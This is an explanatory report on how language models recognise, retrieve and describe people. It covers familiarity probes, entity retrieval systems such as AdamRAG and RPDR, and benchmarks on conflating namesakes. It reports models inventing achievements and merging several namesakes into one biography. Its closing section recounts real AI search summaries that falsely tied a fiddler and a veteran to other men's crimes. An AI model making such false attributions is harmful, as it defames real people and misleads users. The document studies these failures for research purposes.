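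A model can recognize a name and still know very little about the person. For *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model, to describe 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes in one sentence each. At every size, a classifier that read the model's internal state before it answered could separate the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. The table shows how many of the famous athletes each model described correctly in all five attempts.

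| Bielik model | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Strict grading also failed some answers only because they were cut off. Still, the small models mostly failed by crediting the right person with invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Factual knowledge increased with model size, while recognition was already near its maximum in the smallest models. The models' 2,520 answers about all three groups included only two refusals and one hedge.

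When a model answers a question about a person it only half knows, its errors tend to be plausible. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer, such as a better-known film director. In 20% to 40% of cases, the wrong answer appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the correct one did.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which newer models chose between scientists. A learned association between a person and an attribute, such as an institution, award or field, explained their errors better than fame alone. A GPT model at its high setting erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one (8.2% of cases) than when it was not (13.5%). Karpathy's case fits the association explanation, because the model linked a deep-learning researcher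 with a famous deep-learning paper.

### Newer models and retrieved records

Most of the steering experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the effects were already weaker in the larger ones. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered a more recent model, Gemma-4-12B, along a direction for familiarity. Steering one way raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies. Like the earlier experiments, this does not show that the model relies on the direction in normal use.

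Models also differ in how recognition affects their answers. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B never refused in 1,600 answers each, though a classifier could detect familiarity from the internal state of all three. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities, so its training may have made it more cautious about biographies. GPT-5.4's many empty lists for people resemble these refusals, but its weights are not public, so outside researchers can't run the same steering tests on it.

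Brzezinka suggests checking how familiar a name is to the model before it answers, then using that to decide whether to answer from memory, look the person up or abstain. Brzezinka did not try this with a retriever. Such a system would have trouble with people the model only partly knows. For example, it might skip the lookup for Karpathy because the name is familiar. Looking up everyone avoids this problem, but it only helps if the retrieved record changes how the model responds.

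*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) comes close to testing this in current commercial models. Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 celebrities. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone, or choose "cannot determine". The models recognised 93% to 99% of the celebrities. When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, no model gave the remembered answer.

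When the text did not state a person's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the celebrity's name than for an invented one. This happened only with celebrities it recognised, and replacing the name with a placeholder stopped it. Promising a bonus for every specific answer made such errors 12.4 points more common. This suggests that when a model partly knows a person, a record can correct it on the facts the record contains, but a familiar name still prompts it to fill the gaps from memory.

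The opposite problem could occur with Wilson Brown. Even if a record supplied his birth date, the model might decline to give it because his name is unfamiliar. The experiments on familiarity features asked their questions without a record, so they don't show whether this happens. Nguyen and colleagues did include a test that supplies passages, SQuAD 2.0. On average, the ten models leaned towards abstaining on 22% of the questions that the passage answered, and towards answering 39% of those that it did not. Both errors can therefore occur with the text in the prompt, although this test did not vary how familiar the names were.

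## How a person's record is found and given to the model

Retrieval can only help if the database includes the person and the search finds the correct entry to put in the prompt. AdamRAG, which Cekinmez and colleagues presented in September 2025, is a useful example of both stages because they built it for biographies, particularly those of lesser-known people.

### Building the database

AdamRAG searches AdamDB, a collection of 4,016,647 people. The records come from Wikidata by way of another dataset, WikiDBs.

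Wikidata stores every subject as an item with its own identifier and a list of properties, such as an employer or a date of birth. In *WikiDBs*, Vogel, Bodensohn and Binnig (2024) rearranged this material into 100,000 small databases with about 1.6 million tables, mainly as training data for models that work with tables. One table has a row for each author and columns for name, date of birth and place of birth. George Orwell's row lists 25 June 1903 and Motihari, India.

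Where Wikidata has no value, the cell stays empty, and Vogel and colleagues deleted any column with more than half its cells empty. This removes some facts that Wikidata did have. For example, if a table lists 100 scientists and Wikidata has doctoral advisors for only 40 of them, the column is 60% empty and those 40 entries are deleted with it.

To find people in these tables, Cekinmez and colleagues looked for columns with labels such as "surname". They then ran software that recognises names in text and kept the columns that contained mostly people's names. They extracted a record from each row, merged records by name, and matched the results with Wikidata identifiers so that each person would have only one record.

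When duplicates had different values for someone's biography, nationality, birth date or birthplace, Cekinmez and colleagues kept the most frequent one. For example, if two tables give a birth year of 1948 and a third gives 1984, the record has 1948. This removes stray errors, but two tables that agree may contain copies of the same mistake, because all the tables come from Wikidata. Merging by name could also combine two namesakes into one record before their identifiers are used to separate them.

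Cekinmez and colleagues then removed everyone who lacked a biography, birth date, nationality or birthplace, and everyone whose English Wikipedia page had no views in 2024. A missing birth date was enough to exclude someone, however much else Wikidata contained about them. The filters presumably also excluded people with a long article in Polish but none in English. Models often invent facts about people like these, so the filters work against the purpose of the system.

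AdamDB also has people's names in other languages, again from Wikidata. Cekinmez and colleagues count 595 languages in total and give the coverage for eight:

| Language | Share of records with a name in it |
|---|---|
| English | 99.7% |
| Dutch | 85.9% |
| Spanish | 65.1% |
| French | 52.0% |
| German | 48.2% |
| Italian | 39.7% |
| Portuguese | 30.8% |
| Polish | 16.3% |

These figures count names rather than facts, so a record can include a Polish name without having a biography in Polish or drawing on any Polish source. Dutch is well ahead of Spanish, which has many times more speakers, so the figures probably reflect the habits of Wikidata's editors more than how much people have written in each language.

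### Finding one person among several

Cekinmez and colleagues describe the search for a name as a sequence of steps:

1. Look for an exact match of the name in AdamDB.
2. If the result is ambiguous, use embeddings to retrieve similar candidates.
3. Remove candidates of a different nationality, after converting nationalities to modern countries.
4. Remove candidates whose birth date is more than 20 years off.
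5. Compare the remaining biographies with the context of the question, and choose the one with the highest cosine similarity.
6. Add the chosen record to the question and pass both to the language model.

The embeddings in step 2 come from LaBSE, a model that places sentences with the same meaning close together even if they are in different languages.

Imagine that AdamDB contains four people called Halina Rudek:

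| Occupation | Nationality | Born | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Poland | 1931 | Łódź |
| Painter | Poland | 1948 | Kraków |
| Violinist | United States | 1952 | Warsaw |
| Politician | Poland | 1979 | Gdańsk |

A user asks, "Which city does the painter Halina Rudek, a Pole born around 1950, come from?" The exact match returns all four people with that name, so the name is ambiguous. LaBSE finds the same four and a similarly named Czech actress, Helena Rudek. The nationality filter removes the actress and the violinist. The date filter keeps people born between 1930 and 1970, which removes the politician.

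The chemist and the painter are left. If the painter's biography has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the question and the chemist's has 0.86, AdamRAG adds the painter's record to the prompt, and the model can take the answer, Kraków, from it.

This worked because the question contained three correct hints, which most questions don't. Cekinmez and colleagues' example question, about the challenges Marie Curie faced early in her career, gives neither a nationality nor a birth date, and they don't explain where the filters would get them. For Curie this hardly matters, since few people share her name. But if the user asks only "Where does Halina Rudek come from?", the filters have nothing to filter by, and the last step compares four biographies with a question that contains little besides the name, so the choice is close to arbitrary.

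When people share a name, the system could rank them by popularity. In their introduction, Cekinmez and colleagues announce "popularity-weighted retrieval" based on Wikipedia page views, but their description of the pipeline doesn't include it. If the violinist were the most famous Halina Rudek, this weighting would tend to put her first even when the user meant the chemist, and the system is supposed to help with lesser-known people like the chemist.

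A wrong hint does more damage than a missing one because it can make the filter remove the right person. Suppose the user asks about "the Polish violinist Halina Rudek". Calling her Polish is natural because she was born in Warsaw, but her record lists only American nationality, so the filter removes her. The last step then picks the best remaining candidate, however poor the match, because the pipeline as described sets no minimum similarity. The model might receive the painter's record and answer "Kraków" from it, which would be wrong for the violinist.

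The date filter can fail in the same way. If the user thinks the painter was born in 1970, the window runs from 1950 to 1990, which excludes the painter by two years but keeps the politician. The window is also too wide to separate people of similar age. In the successful search it left both the chemist and the painter, who are 17 years apart, and only the word "painter" could tell them apart.

AdamRAG can also start from a photograph. It retrieves the 100 most similar faces, applies the same two filters, and keeps up to five candidates.

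### Weighing the hints instead of filtering

These filters reject a record over a single mismatch. Statisticians who link databases have long used a more forgiving method, which Fellegi and Sunter introduced in 1969. Dasanaike (2026) describes this standard approach in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. It compares two records field by field and treats each match as evidence that they belong to the same person. Some fields count more than others. A shared birth year is strong evidence because different people rarely have the same one.

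Suppose, with made-up percentages, that two records of the same person agree on nationality 90% of the time, and records of different people named Halina Rudek agree 50% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that two records describe the same person by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For birth year, suppose the figures are 90% and 2%. A match multiplies the odds by 45, and a mismatch by about 0.1.

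Now the user asks about the Polish Halina Rudek born in 1952. The violinist has the wrong nationality but the right year, so her odds change by a factor of 0.2 × 45 = 9. The painter has the right nationality but the wrong year, so her odds change by a factor of 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The violinist therefore ranks well above the painter, whereas AdamRAG's filter would have excluded her.

Dasanaike tested this approach on North Carolina voters who had moved house. The software had to find each of them among the records of one million voters, using only name and birth year. Every method compared linked nearly all of them correctly. This is encouraging for lookup, but people who ask a chatbot about someone seldom know that person's birth year.

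The older programs compare names by spelling. On one common measure, "Robert" and "Roberta" have a similarity of 0.97, but "Robert" and "Bob" only 0.50. These programs also find few matches between names in different scripts. Dasanaike's program, EnsembleLink, collects up to 30 candidates by embedding and up to 30 by short sequences of letters, then ranks them with four different scorers. A scorer gets little weight if its first choice seldom matches the consensus. EnsembleLink can also leave a query unmatched when no candidate scores high enough. However, the older programs did better than EnsembleLink when Dasanaike removed the right record for one voter in five and set cutoffs without any labelled examples.

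### What fixed fields gain and lose

A search could also return running text, such as a passage from Wikipedia. A structured record has the advantage of a label for each value, while a reader of a passage must often work out what a date or a pronoun refers to. If a program cuts a biography into 100-word pieces, as in the experiment by Chiang and Lee, one piece might begin "She moved there in 1971 and taught until her death", with the name in the previous piece. A search for Halina Rudek could easily miss this piece, and a model that received it would have to guess who "she" was.

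Fixed fields also let a program compare candidates. AdamRAG can check nationality and birth date because every record has both. With plain text, a program would first have to extract these details, and it might take the wrong date from a sentence that mentions two people.

But a record has no place for a fact without a field, and fields are bad at anything that needs explaining. A single nationality field can't show that the violinist grew up Polish and became American at 30, as a text could. If historians disagree about a birth date, a text can describe the dispute, whereas AdamDB keeps only the most frequent date and gives no sign of doubt. AdamDB reduces this problem by also storing a written biography, so it is a mixture of structured records and text.

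Another option is to turn the fields into sentences, so that an ordinary text retriever can search them. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images and text. The researchers added about 140 million passages made from Wikidata facts, along with lookups in Google's Knowledge Graph, a similar database, for names the system didn't recognise. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 52.7% on the less popular half of subjects, and from 70.1% to 71.4% on the more popular half. The two additions were tested together, so the result doesn't show how much the rewritten records contributed. The larger gain on less popular subjects suggests that extra records help most where Wikipedia has little information.

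Developers no longer need to build a database like AdamDB to try this. According to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*, Wikidata now has its own embedding search, which language models can reach through a standard interface. When the article appeared, the service accepted queries in English, French and Arabic.

### Why embeddings miss rare names

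Embeddings are good at matching "thesis" with "dissertation" but bad at names. The retriever compresses each passage, which may contain dozens of details, into one list of numbers. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that this list often captures what kind of thing a question is about without distinguishing one name from its neighbours. The embedding of "Where was Arve Furset born?" may capture that the question is about a birthplace, yet lie as close to passages about other people's birthplaces as to passages about Furset's.

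Older search programs match words instead. The standard method, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, and rare words earn the most. In simplified form,

weight of a word = ln(passages in the collection / passages that contain the word)

If "born" appears in 2 million of a collection's 21 million passages, it has a weight of ln(10.5), or 2.4. If "Furset" appears in only 20, it has a weight of ln(1,050,000), or 13.9, so the name dominates the search because it is rare. An embedding model, by contrast, has learned little about where to place the name, because it seldom appeared in the training data.

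Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, showed how large the difference could be. They built EntityQuestions, a set of 24 kinds of simple questions, from Wikidata facts and searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for the answers. The embedding retriever was DPR, which had beaten BM25 by 80.1% to 64.4% on Natural Questions, a standard set of general questions. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top 20 passages.

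| Question | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Where was … educated? | 26.4% | 73.1% |
| Who is … married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |
| All 24 kinds | 49.7% | 72.0% |

The gap between DPR and BM25 was especially large for questions about people. DPR did well on the most common names but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was much less affected by how common a name was.

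These figures are out of date, and newer embedding retrievers are much better. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025) tested several on the same questions in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*. The model bge-base found the answer 71.0% of the time and e5-base 72.4%, compared with 71.2% for BM25, so the two approaches are now about level on average on EntityQuestions.

The average does not show the difference between rare and well-known subjects. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, using EntityQuestions and PopQA, a similar set of questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. Here a retriever succeeded if the answer appeared in its top ten passages. The last row shows the paper's own retriever, also called RPDR.

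| | PopQA, rare | PopQA, well known | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% | 42.9% | 57.3% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% |

NV-Embed, which is built on a large language model, beat word matching by 36 percentage points on well-known subjects in PopQA but lost by nearly eight points on rare ones. On EntityQuestions the two were practically tied for rare subjects, so NV-Embed's weakness on them depends on the test.

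In all these figures, a search counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the retrieved passages. For a question about where someone was born, a passage about a different person from the same city would count. The rate of finding the right person must therefore be somewhat lower.

AdamRAG avoids part of this problem by starting with an exact match. If the name the user types exactly matches only one person in the database, the rarity of the name doesn't matter. Embeddings matter when several people share the name, and perhaps when the spelling differs. Cekinmez and colleagues don't make clear whether a name with no exact match counts as "ambiguous" and goes on to the embedding step. If it doesn't, a search for "Adam Tauman Kalai" would not find a record under "Adam Kalai".

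### Attempts to improve the search

One remedy is to train the retriever on the kind of question it gets wrong. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace questions worded like the test questions, but with names that shared no words with those in the test. Its success on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25. DPR uses one network for questions and another for passages, and most of the improvement came from the passage network. Updating it alone gave 72.8%, while updating only the question network gave 45.4%. Before the training, the embeddings of passages that answered birthplace questions were clustered together, so even a better embedding of the question could not pick out the right passage.

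The improvement did not carry over to other questions. After training on birthplaces, DPR's score across all 24 kinds of question rose only from 49.7% to 56.2%, and its score on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

Zhang and colleagues chose their training examples more carefully. They generated questions about little-viewed subjects from Wikidata, then used a second model to reconstruct each text from its embedding. They kept the examples that could be reconstructed, because the embedding must have preserved the name. They then trained Contriever on these examples to produce RPDR.

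On rare subjects in PopQA, success rose from 52.3% to 74.5%. About two thirds of this improvement came from training on questions about rare subjects, since a random selection of the same size reached 66.8%. The new questions also came from templates similar to the test's, which probably helped. Users phrase questions in many more ways, so the improvement in practice may be smaller.

In one of their examples, the question was where John XIX was born. Contriever returned a passage about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch from Latakia in Syria, while RPDR found one about Pope John XIX, who was born in Rome. RPDR still had trouble with names that contain rare characters or unusual word forms, such as that of the Hungarian footballer Ernő Noskó. Such names accounted for 72% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues examined. BM25 handles them better, so the team trained a small classifier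 to send each question to either RPDR or BM25, which raised success on rare PopQA subjects to 79.1%.

Once a passage is found, the model still has to answer correctly from it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 41.4% of the questions about rare subjects in PopQA when given passages retrieved by RPDR, compared with 30.5% when given passages from BM25 and 22.7% without retrieved passages.

Yamada and colleagues gave the retriever a dictionary of names built from the links between Wikipedia articles. When a name in the question matches an entry, the retriever receives an extra embedding for each subject the name could refer to. These embeddings come from passages that link to the subject, with the name blanked out, so they represent what people write about the subject rather than how its name is spelled. An added layer learns which embeddings to use for each question. This raised bge-base's score on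 EntityQuestions from 71.0% to 76.8%.

When a name could refer to several people, the method, unlike AdamRAG's filters, keeps all the candidates instead of choosing one early. Developers can also add a new person without retraining the retriever, but they need passages that link to that person, and an obscure person may have none.

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which subjects a retriever would miss. They took random Wikidata subjects with an English Wikipedia article and listed the subjects linked to each. For Adam Kalai, these might include Carnegie Mellon and Avrim Blum. They used the opening paragraph about each linked subject as a query. The retriever then ranked 800 paragraphs, only one of them about the original subject, and succeeded if it placed that paragraph in the top 50.

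retrieval probability score = successful queries / all queries for that subject

Contriever averaged about 0.11, little better than the 50/800, or 0.06, expected from random ranking. However, the queries were paragraphs about something related to the target, not questions that named it. The result therefore applies more to questions that describe a person indirectly, such as "Who wrote a thesis on online algorithms under Avrim Blum?", than to a search for "Adam Kalai".

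Taghavi and colleagues could estimate this score from a subject's embedding alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78 depending on the retriever. Their program, ARGUS, uses the estimates to repair a collection before anyone searches it. It picks out the names in each document and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. It then uses word matching to find two Wikipedia opening paragraphs for each flagged name. In one version, it adds copies of the document with these paragraphs attached.

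Across eight retrievers and three benchmarks, ARGUS improved rankings by an average of 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 for the top ten, on a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmarks test searches that require reasoning, not searches for biographies, so they don't measure whether ARGUS confuses people who share a name. It could, because it looks up the paragraphs by name. It might attach a paragraph about the violinist Halina Rudek to a document about the chemist of the same name.

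### Memory inside the retriever

Even a retriever that knows a name well can be biased, because it is itself built on a language model with a memory. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, wrote pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer. They then measured how strongly each retriever's language model expected one answer over the other:

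expectation = log(probability of the standard answer) − log(probability of the alternative)

The stronger the expectation, the more the retriever tended to favour the sentence with the expected answer. This held for all eight retrievers, with correlations from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for one of the two much newer Qwen3-Embedding models. The effect persisted but was weaker, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.30, when the sentence with the expected answer stated a different kind of fact about the same subject and so did not answer the question.

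If a retriever's language model wrongly associates Kalai with Harvard, the retriever would favor a passage that mentions Harvard over one that mentions Carnegie Mellon when asked "Where did Adam Kalai get his PhD?" The search itself could then be influenced by the kind of false memory it is supposed to correct. Avigad and colleagues tested only short template sentences and answers that the retriever's model treats as a single unit of text. They also selected cases where the retriever already expected the standard answer, so their figures don't show how often this would change the result of an ordinary search.

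A model that can search repeatedly may recover from a bad first result. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested this on entity linking, the task of deciding which database entry a name refers to. A model with 8 billion weights searched Wikipedia, reasoned about what it found, and searched again. Retrieval improved its results by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% for subjects with sparse Wikidata entries. Reasoning without retrieval had no significant effect on rare subjects. Sparse entries and coverage in few Wikipedia language editions also hurt performance more than page views, AdamDB's measure of popularity, would suggest. Even with repeated searches, 72% of the remaining errors occurred because the system never found the right entry.

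## People who share a name

A search that finds the right person's entry may also return entries about namesakes (other people with the same name). A model given text about several of these people may combine the facts into what reads as one person's life, which is called conflation.

GPT-4o made up a thesis title for Adam Kalai, so a search for that title would have exposed the error. Checking statements one by one may not expose a biography that conflates people with the same name, because each statement can have a real source. Retrieval gives the model real facts, which makes it less likely to invent any, but those facts may belong to different people.

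### The two Dick Hanleys

Chiang and Lee designed their biography experiment to provoke this error. Their collection, AmbigBio, contains 500 names chosen at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles about different subjects with the same name. On average, 4.6 people in Wikipedia shared each name. The five passages retrieved for each name covered about 2.2 of these people.

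One of the names was Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has an article about a swimmer of that name who was born in 1936 and another about an American football coach who died in 1970. Llama-13b-chat, a model from Meta, wrote a biography of a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such person existed, but one article or the other supported each statement, so the biography's FActScore was 100%.

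A biography of the explorer John Hemming also had a FActScore of 100%, though it combined facts about three people. It correctly gave his birthplace as Vancouver and described his work on the Incas, but added one namesake's school and another's physics degree from Oxford.

The models had the information they needed to avoid mixing up namesakes. Chiang and Lee left the Wikipedia article titles in the prompt, including the distinguishing words in brackets, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". They also told the models to cite the passages they used, but citations don't reveal the mix-up, because each one can point to a passage that does support the sentence.

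### Scoring facts by person

FActScore counts a fact as supported if the source supports it for anyone of that name. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore (the D is for "disambiguation"), ties each fact to one person:

1. Break the text into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same individual.
3. Link each group to the real person who fits it best.
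4. Check the facts in the group against that person's article only.

D-FActScore = facts supported by the article on their group's person / all atomic facts

Two of the imaginary Halina Rudeks are a Polish painter born in Kraków in 1948 and an American violinist born in Warsaw in 1952. A model might write, "Halina Rudek is a Polish painter who was born in Kraków in 1952." All four facts seem to describe one woman, and they fit the painter best, but the birth year is the violinist's.

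| Atomic fact | Does any Halina Rudek's record support it? | Does the painter's record support it? |
|---|---|---|
| She is Polish | Yes | Yes |
| She is a painter | Yes | Yes |
| She was born in Kraków | Yes | Yes |
| She was born in 1952 | Yes (the violinist's) | No |
| Score | FActScore: 4/4 = 100% | D-FActScore: 3/4 = 75% |

The model could have stated the same facts without misleading anyone: "One Halina Rudek is a Polish painter who was born in Kraków. Another is a violinist who was born in 1952." The facts now form two groups, each with its own record, and both scores are 100%.

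D-FActScore is also limited, because it measures whether the model mixed people up but not whether it described the right one. If the user meant a chemist and the model wrote an accurate biography of a painter with the same name, the score is still 100%, because the metric compares the text with whichever namesake fits it.

Chiang and Lee hired three annotators to grade 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give the average number of people a reader would think each biography was about and the number whose facts it actually contained.

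| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people | Actual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama-13b-chat almost always wrote what looked like one biography, but each text drew on facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person in the passages. ChatGPT's score still fell by six points, probably because it attributed some facts to the wrong person of that name.

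Llama-13b-chat beat Tulu on FActScore but did worse on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama-13b-chat was good at copying sentences from the passages, whereas Tulu copied less but was better at telling apart people who share a name. A model can therefore copy its sources accurately and still produce a false biography by combining facts about different people.

A larger model hardly helped. When Chiang and Lee used GPT-3.5 to grade biographies for all 500 names, Llama-13b-chat scored 86.0% on D-FActScore and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 86.4%. These figures are probably too high, since GPT-3.5 gave Llama-13b-chat 86.4% on biographies that the annotators scored at 78.4%. Chiang and Lee also tried adding sample biographies of people with shared names to the prompt. This raised some models' scores and lowered others', perhaps because each sample described only one person and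 so didn't show the model how to present several.

### Five kinds of answer

A biography gives a model many opportunities to mix people up. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) instead used single questions, which make the kinds of error easier to separate. They looked for pairs of Wikipedia passages that covered similar topics but described different subjects with the same name, and had a language model write a question that the two passages answered differently. They then searched the articles on other subjects of that name for further answers. This produced 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. The subjects include places and organisations as well as people.

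In the main test, the prompt contained only passages with an answer, so the retriever could not have caused any errors. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The table shows the five kinds of answer that Lee and colleagues distinguish and how often three of the models gave each kind.

| Kind of answer | Example | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 |
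|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every answer, each with its full name | Felix Grundy 1829–1838, Joseph R. Grundy 1929–1930 | 39% | 33% | 7% |
| Partial: only some of the answers, with full names | Felix Grundy 1829–1838 | 25% | 42% | 47% |
| Ambiguous: one answer, without saying whose | Senator Grundy 1829–1838 | 12% | 4% | 19% |
| Merged: several answers, without saying whose | Senator Grundy 1929–1930 "and again" 1829–1838 | 21% | 19% | 20% |
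| No answer | The passages don't say | 3% | 2% | 7% |

The merged example comes from Llama2-7b and is obviously wrong, because one person could not have served in the Senate at dates a hundred years apart. If the two Grundys had served in neighbouring decades, the sentence would have looked normal.

All three models merged answers about a fifth of the time, but they differed a lot in how often they gave a complete answer. Few of these errors were inventions. For every model and setting, at least 84% of the words in the answers came from the supplied passages.

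Showing GPT-4 two examples of complete answers raised its share of complete answers to 59% and cut merged ones to 13%. Unlike the sample biographies in Chiang and Lee's experiment, these examples described each namesake separately. Irrelevant passages, which real retrievers routinely return, made GPT-4's answers worse. When Lee and colleagues added other retrieved passages to bring the total to five, the proportion of the correct answers' words that appeared in its responses fell from 63% to 51%.

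### One person's text or several

Lee and colleagues checked whether the models were just bad at finding answers in these passages by giving them only one passage per question. The proportion of the correct answer's words in GPT-4's responses rose from 63% to about 86%, so much of the difficulty came from having several passages at once. *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison with its own benchmark, WhoQA, which asks about a property that several namesakes have, such as "What is George Washington's occupation?" The supporting texts for this question are about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist.

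WhoQA contains 5,152 questions about 13 properties, and each question has two to eight answers. Two annotators checked that the texts supported the answers. When the prompt covered several people, a response counted as correct only if it gave the answer for each of them. In the last column, the prompt also included worked examples and a warning about the conflict.

| Model | One person's text | Several people's texts | Several, with a warning |
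|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91.8% | 12.7% | 34.4% |

Having to get several answers right explains only a small part of the drop. The average question has 3.25 answers. If GPT-3.5 had found each one 97.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would have found all of them in about 93% of cases (0.979 to the power 3.25), but it did so in 36.0%.

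These scores don't measure conflation, because a model can fail in several ways. For each model, Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses that contained none of the right answers. GPT-3.5 gave no answer in 99% of these. It often pointed out that the texts were about several people and asked which one the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8% and often gave the answer for just one person. The table counts both kinds of response as failures, but only the one-person answers would leave a user with a false belief.

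### What a good answer would be

A model given only a shared name can return a clarifying question, a separate answer for each namesake, or an answer about the most likely one. The benchmarks mostly reward listing the namesakes separately. Lee and colleagues consider a complete list ideal and an answer that merges the namesakes the most problematic, though they accept that a single answer can be more useful than none when one person is much more likely. Pham and colleagues also want models to present all the answers, with citations, and let the user decide. They call a clarifying question safe but of no direct benefit, because the user has to read all the texts to answer it.

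That objection seems too strong when the question is about a person. Someone who asks about Halina Rudek usually knows whether they mean the painter or the chemist. If the model names the options, the user can choose without reading anything else.

Picking the most likely person works well for very famous names. If 95% of the people who ask about George Washington mean the president, this policy is wrong for one user in twenty. But if users are equally likely to mean any of the four Halina Rudeks, it's wrong for three in four. When it errs, it always passes over the less well-known person, whom lookup is supposed to help. The models that Chiang and Lee tested didn't follow this policy consistently. When the passages covered several namesakes and a model wrote about only one, it chose the one with the most Wikipedia page views in 45% to 55% of cases.

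A list covers only the people the search returned. In AmbigBio the passages described 2.2 people on average, but Wikipedia had 4.6 for each name, so even a perfect list of the people in the prompt would have left out about half of those on Wikipedia. The gap must be far larger for private individuals, since most have no article. The best answer to a bare name is therefore probably a short list followed by a question, so that the user can say if none of these people is the right one.

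### Newer systems

The models in these three studies date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far better at reading several documents at once and probably merge people less often, but the old percentages don't show how much less often.

Wang and Song's test of 2026 models is encouraging, because the models followed a text about a celebrity's namesake even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. However, each text was about only one person, so the test didn't cover searches that return texts about two people with the same name.

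Unusual names cause a different problem, because a system can't look someone up if it doesn't recognise that a word is a person's name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on rare names one letter away from the name of something else, such as a place, organisation or mineral. The models recognised these names 20% to 40% less often than common first names. Newer generations generally did better.

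### Merged identities in real search results

Widely used search products still mistake one person for another. In December 2025, a Google AI Overview, a summary shown above ordinary search results, falsely stated that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had convictions for sexual assault and other offences. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia saw the claims and cancelled a concert he was due to give. The summary had blended MacIsaac's biography with another man's, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The First Nation apologised, and MacIsaac told the Lethbridge Herald (2025) that Google had also apologised.

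The other man shared only MacIsaac's last name, so two people can be conflated even when only part of their names match. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He ended the case on 29 July, so it produced no ruling on who is responsible for such a summary (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

An earlier case involved Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and two men described in Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran. Jeffrey Battle, who spells his first name differently, belonged to a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bing's summary introduced the veteran as "The Aerospace Professor" and went on, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the word "however"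 joined the two biographies into one.

The summary linked to the convicted man's Wikipedia page, according to the veteran's complaint, as quoted in BCLP's *AI and your business libel risks*. The sentence was accurate about that man, so checking it against the source would have confirmed it. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration, so there may never be a public decision.

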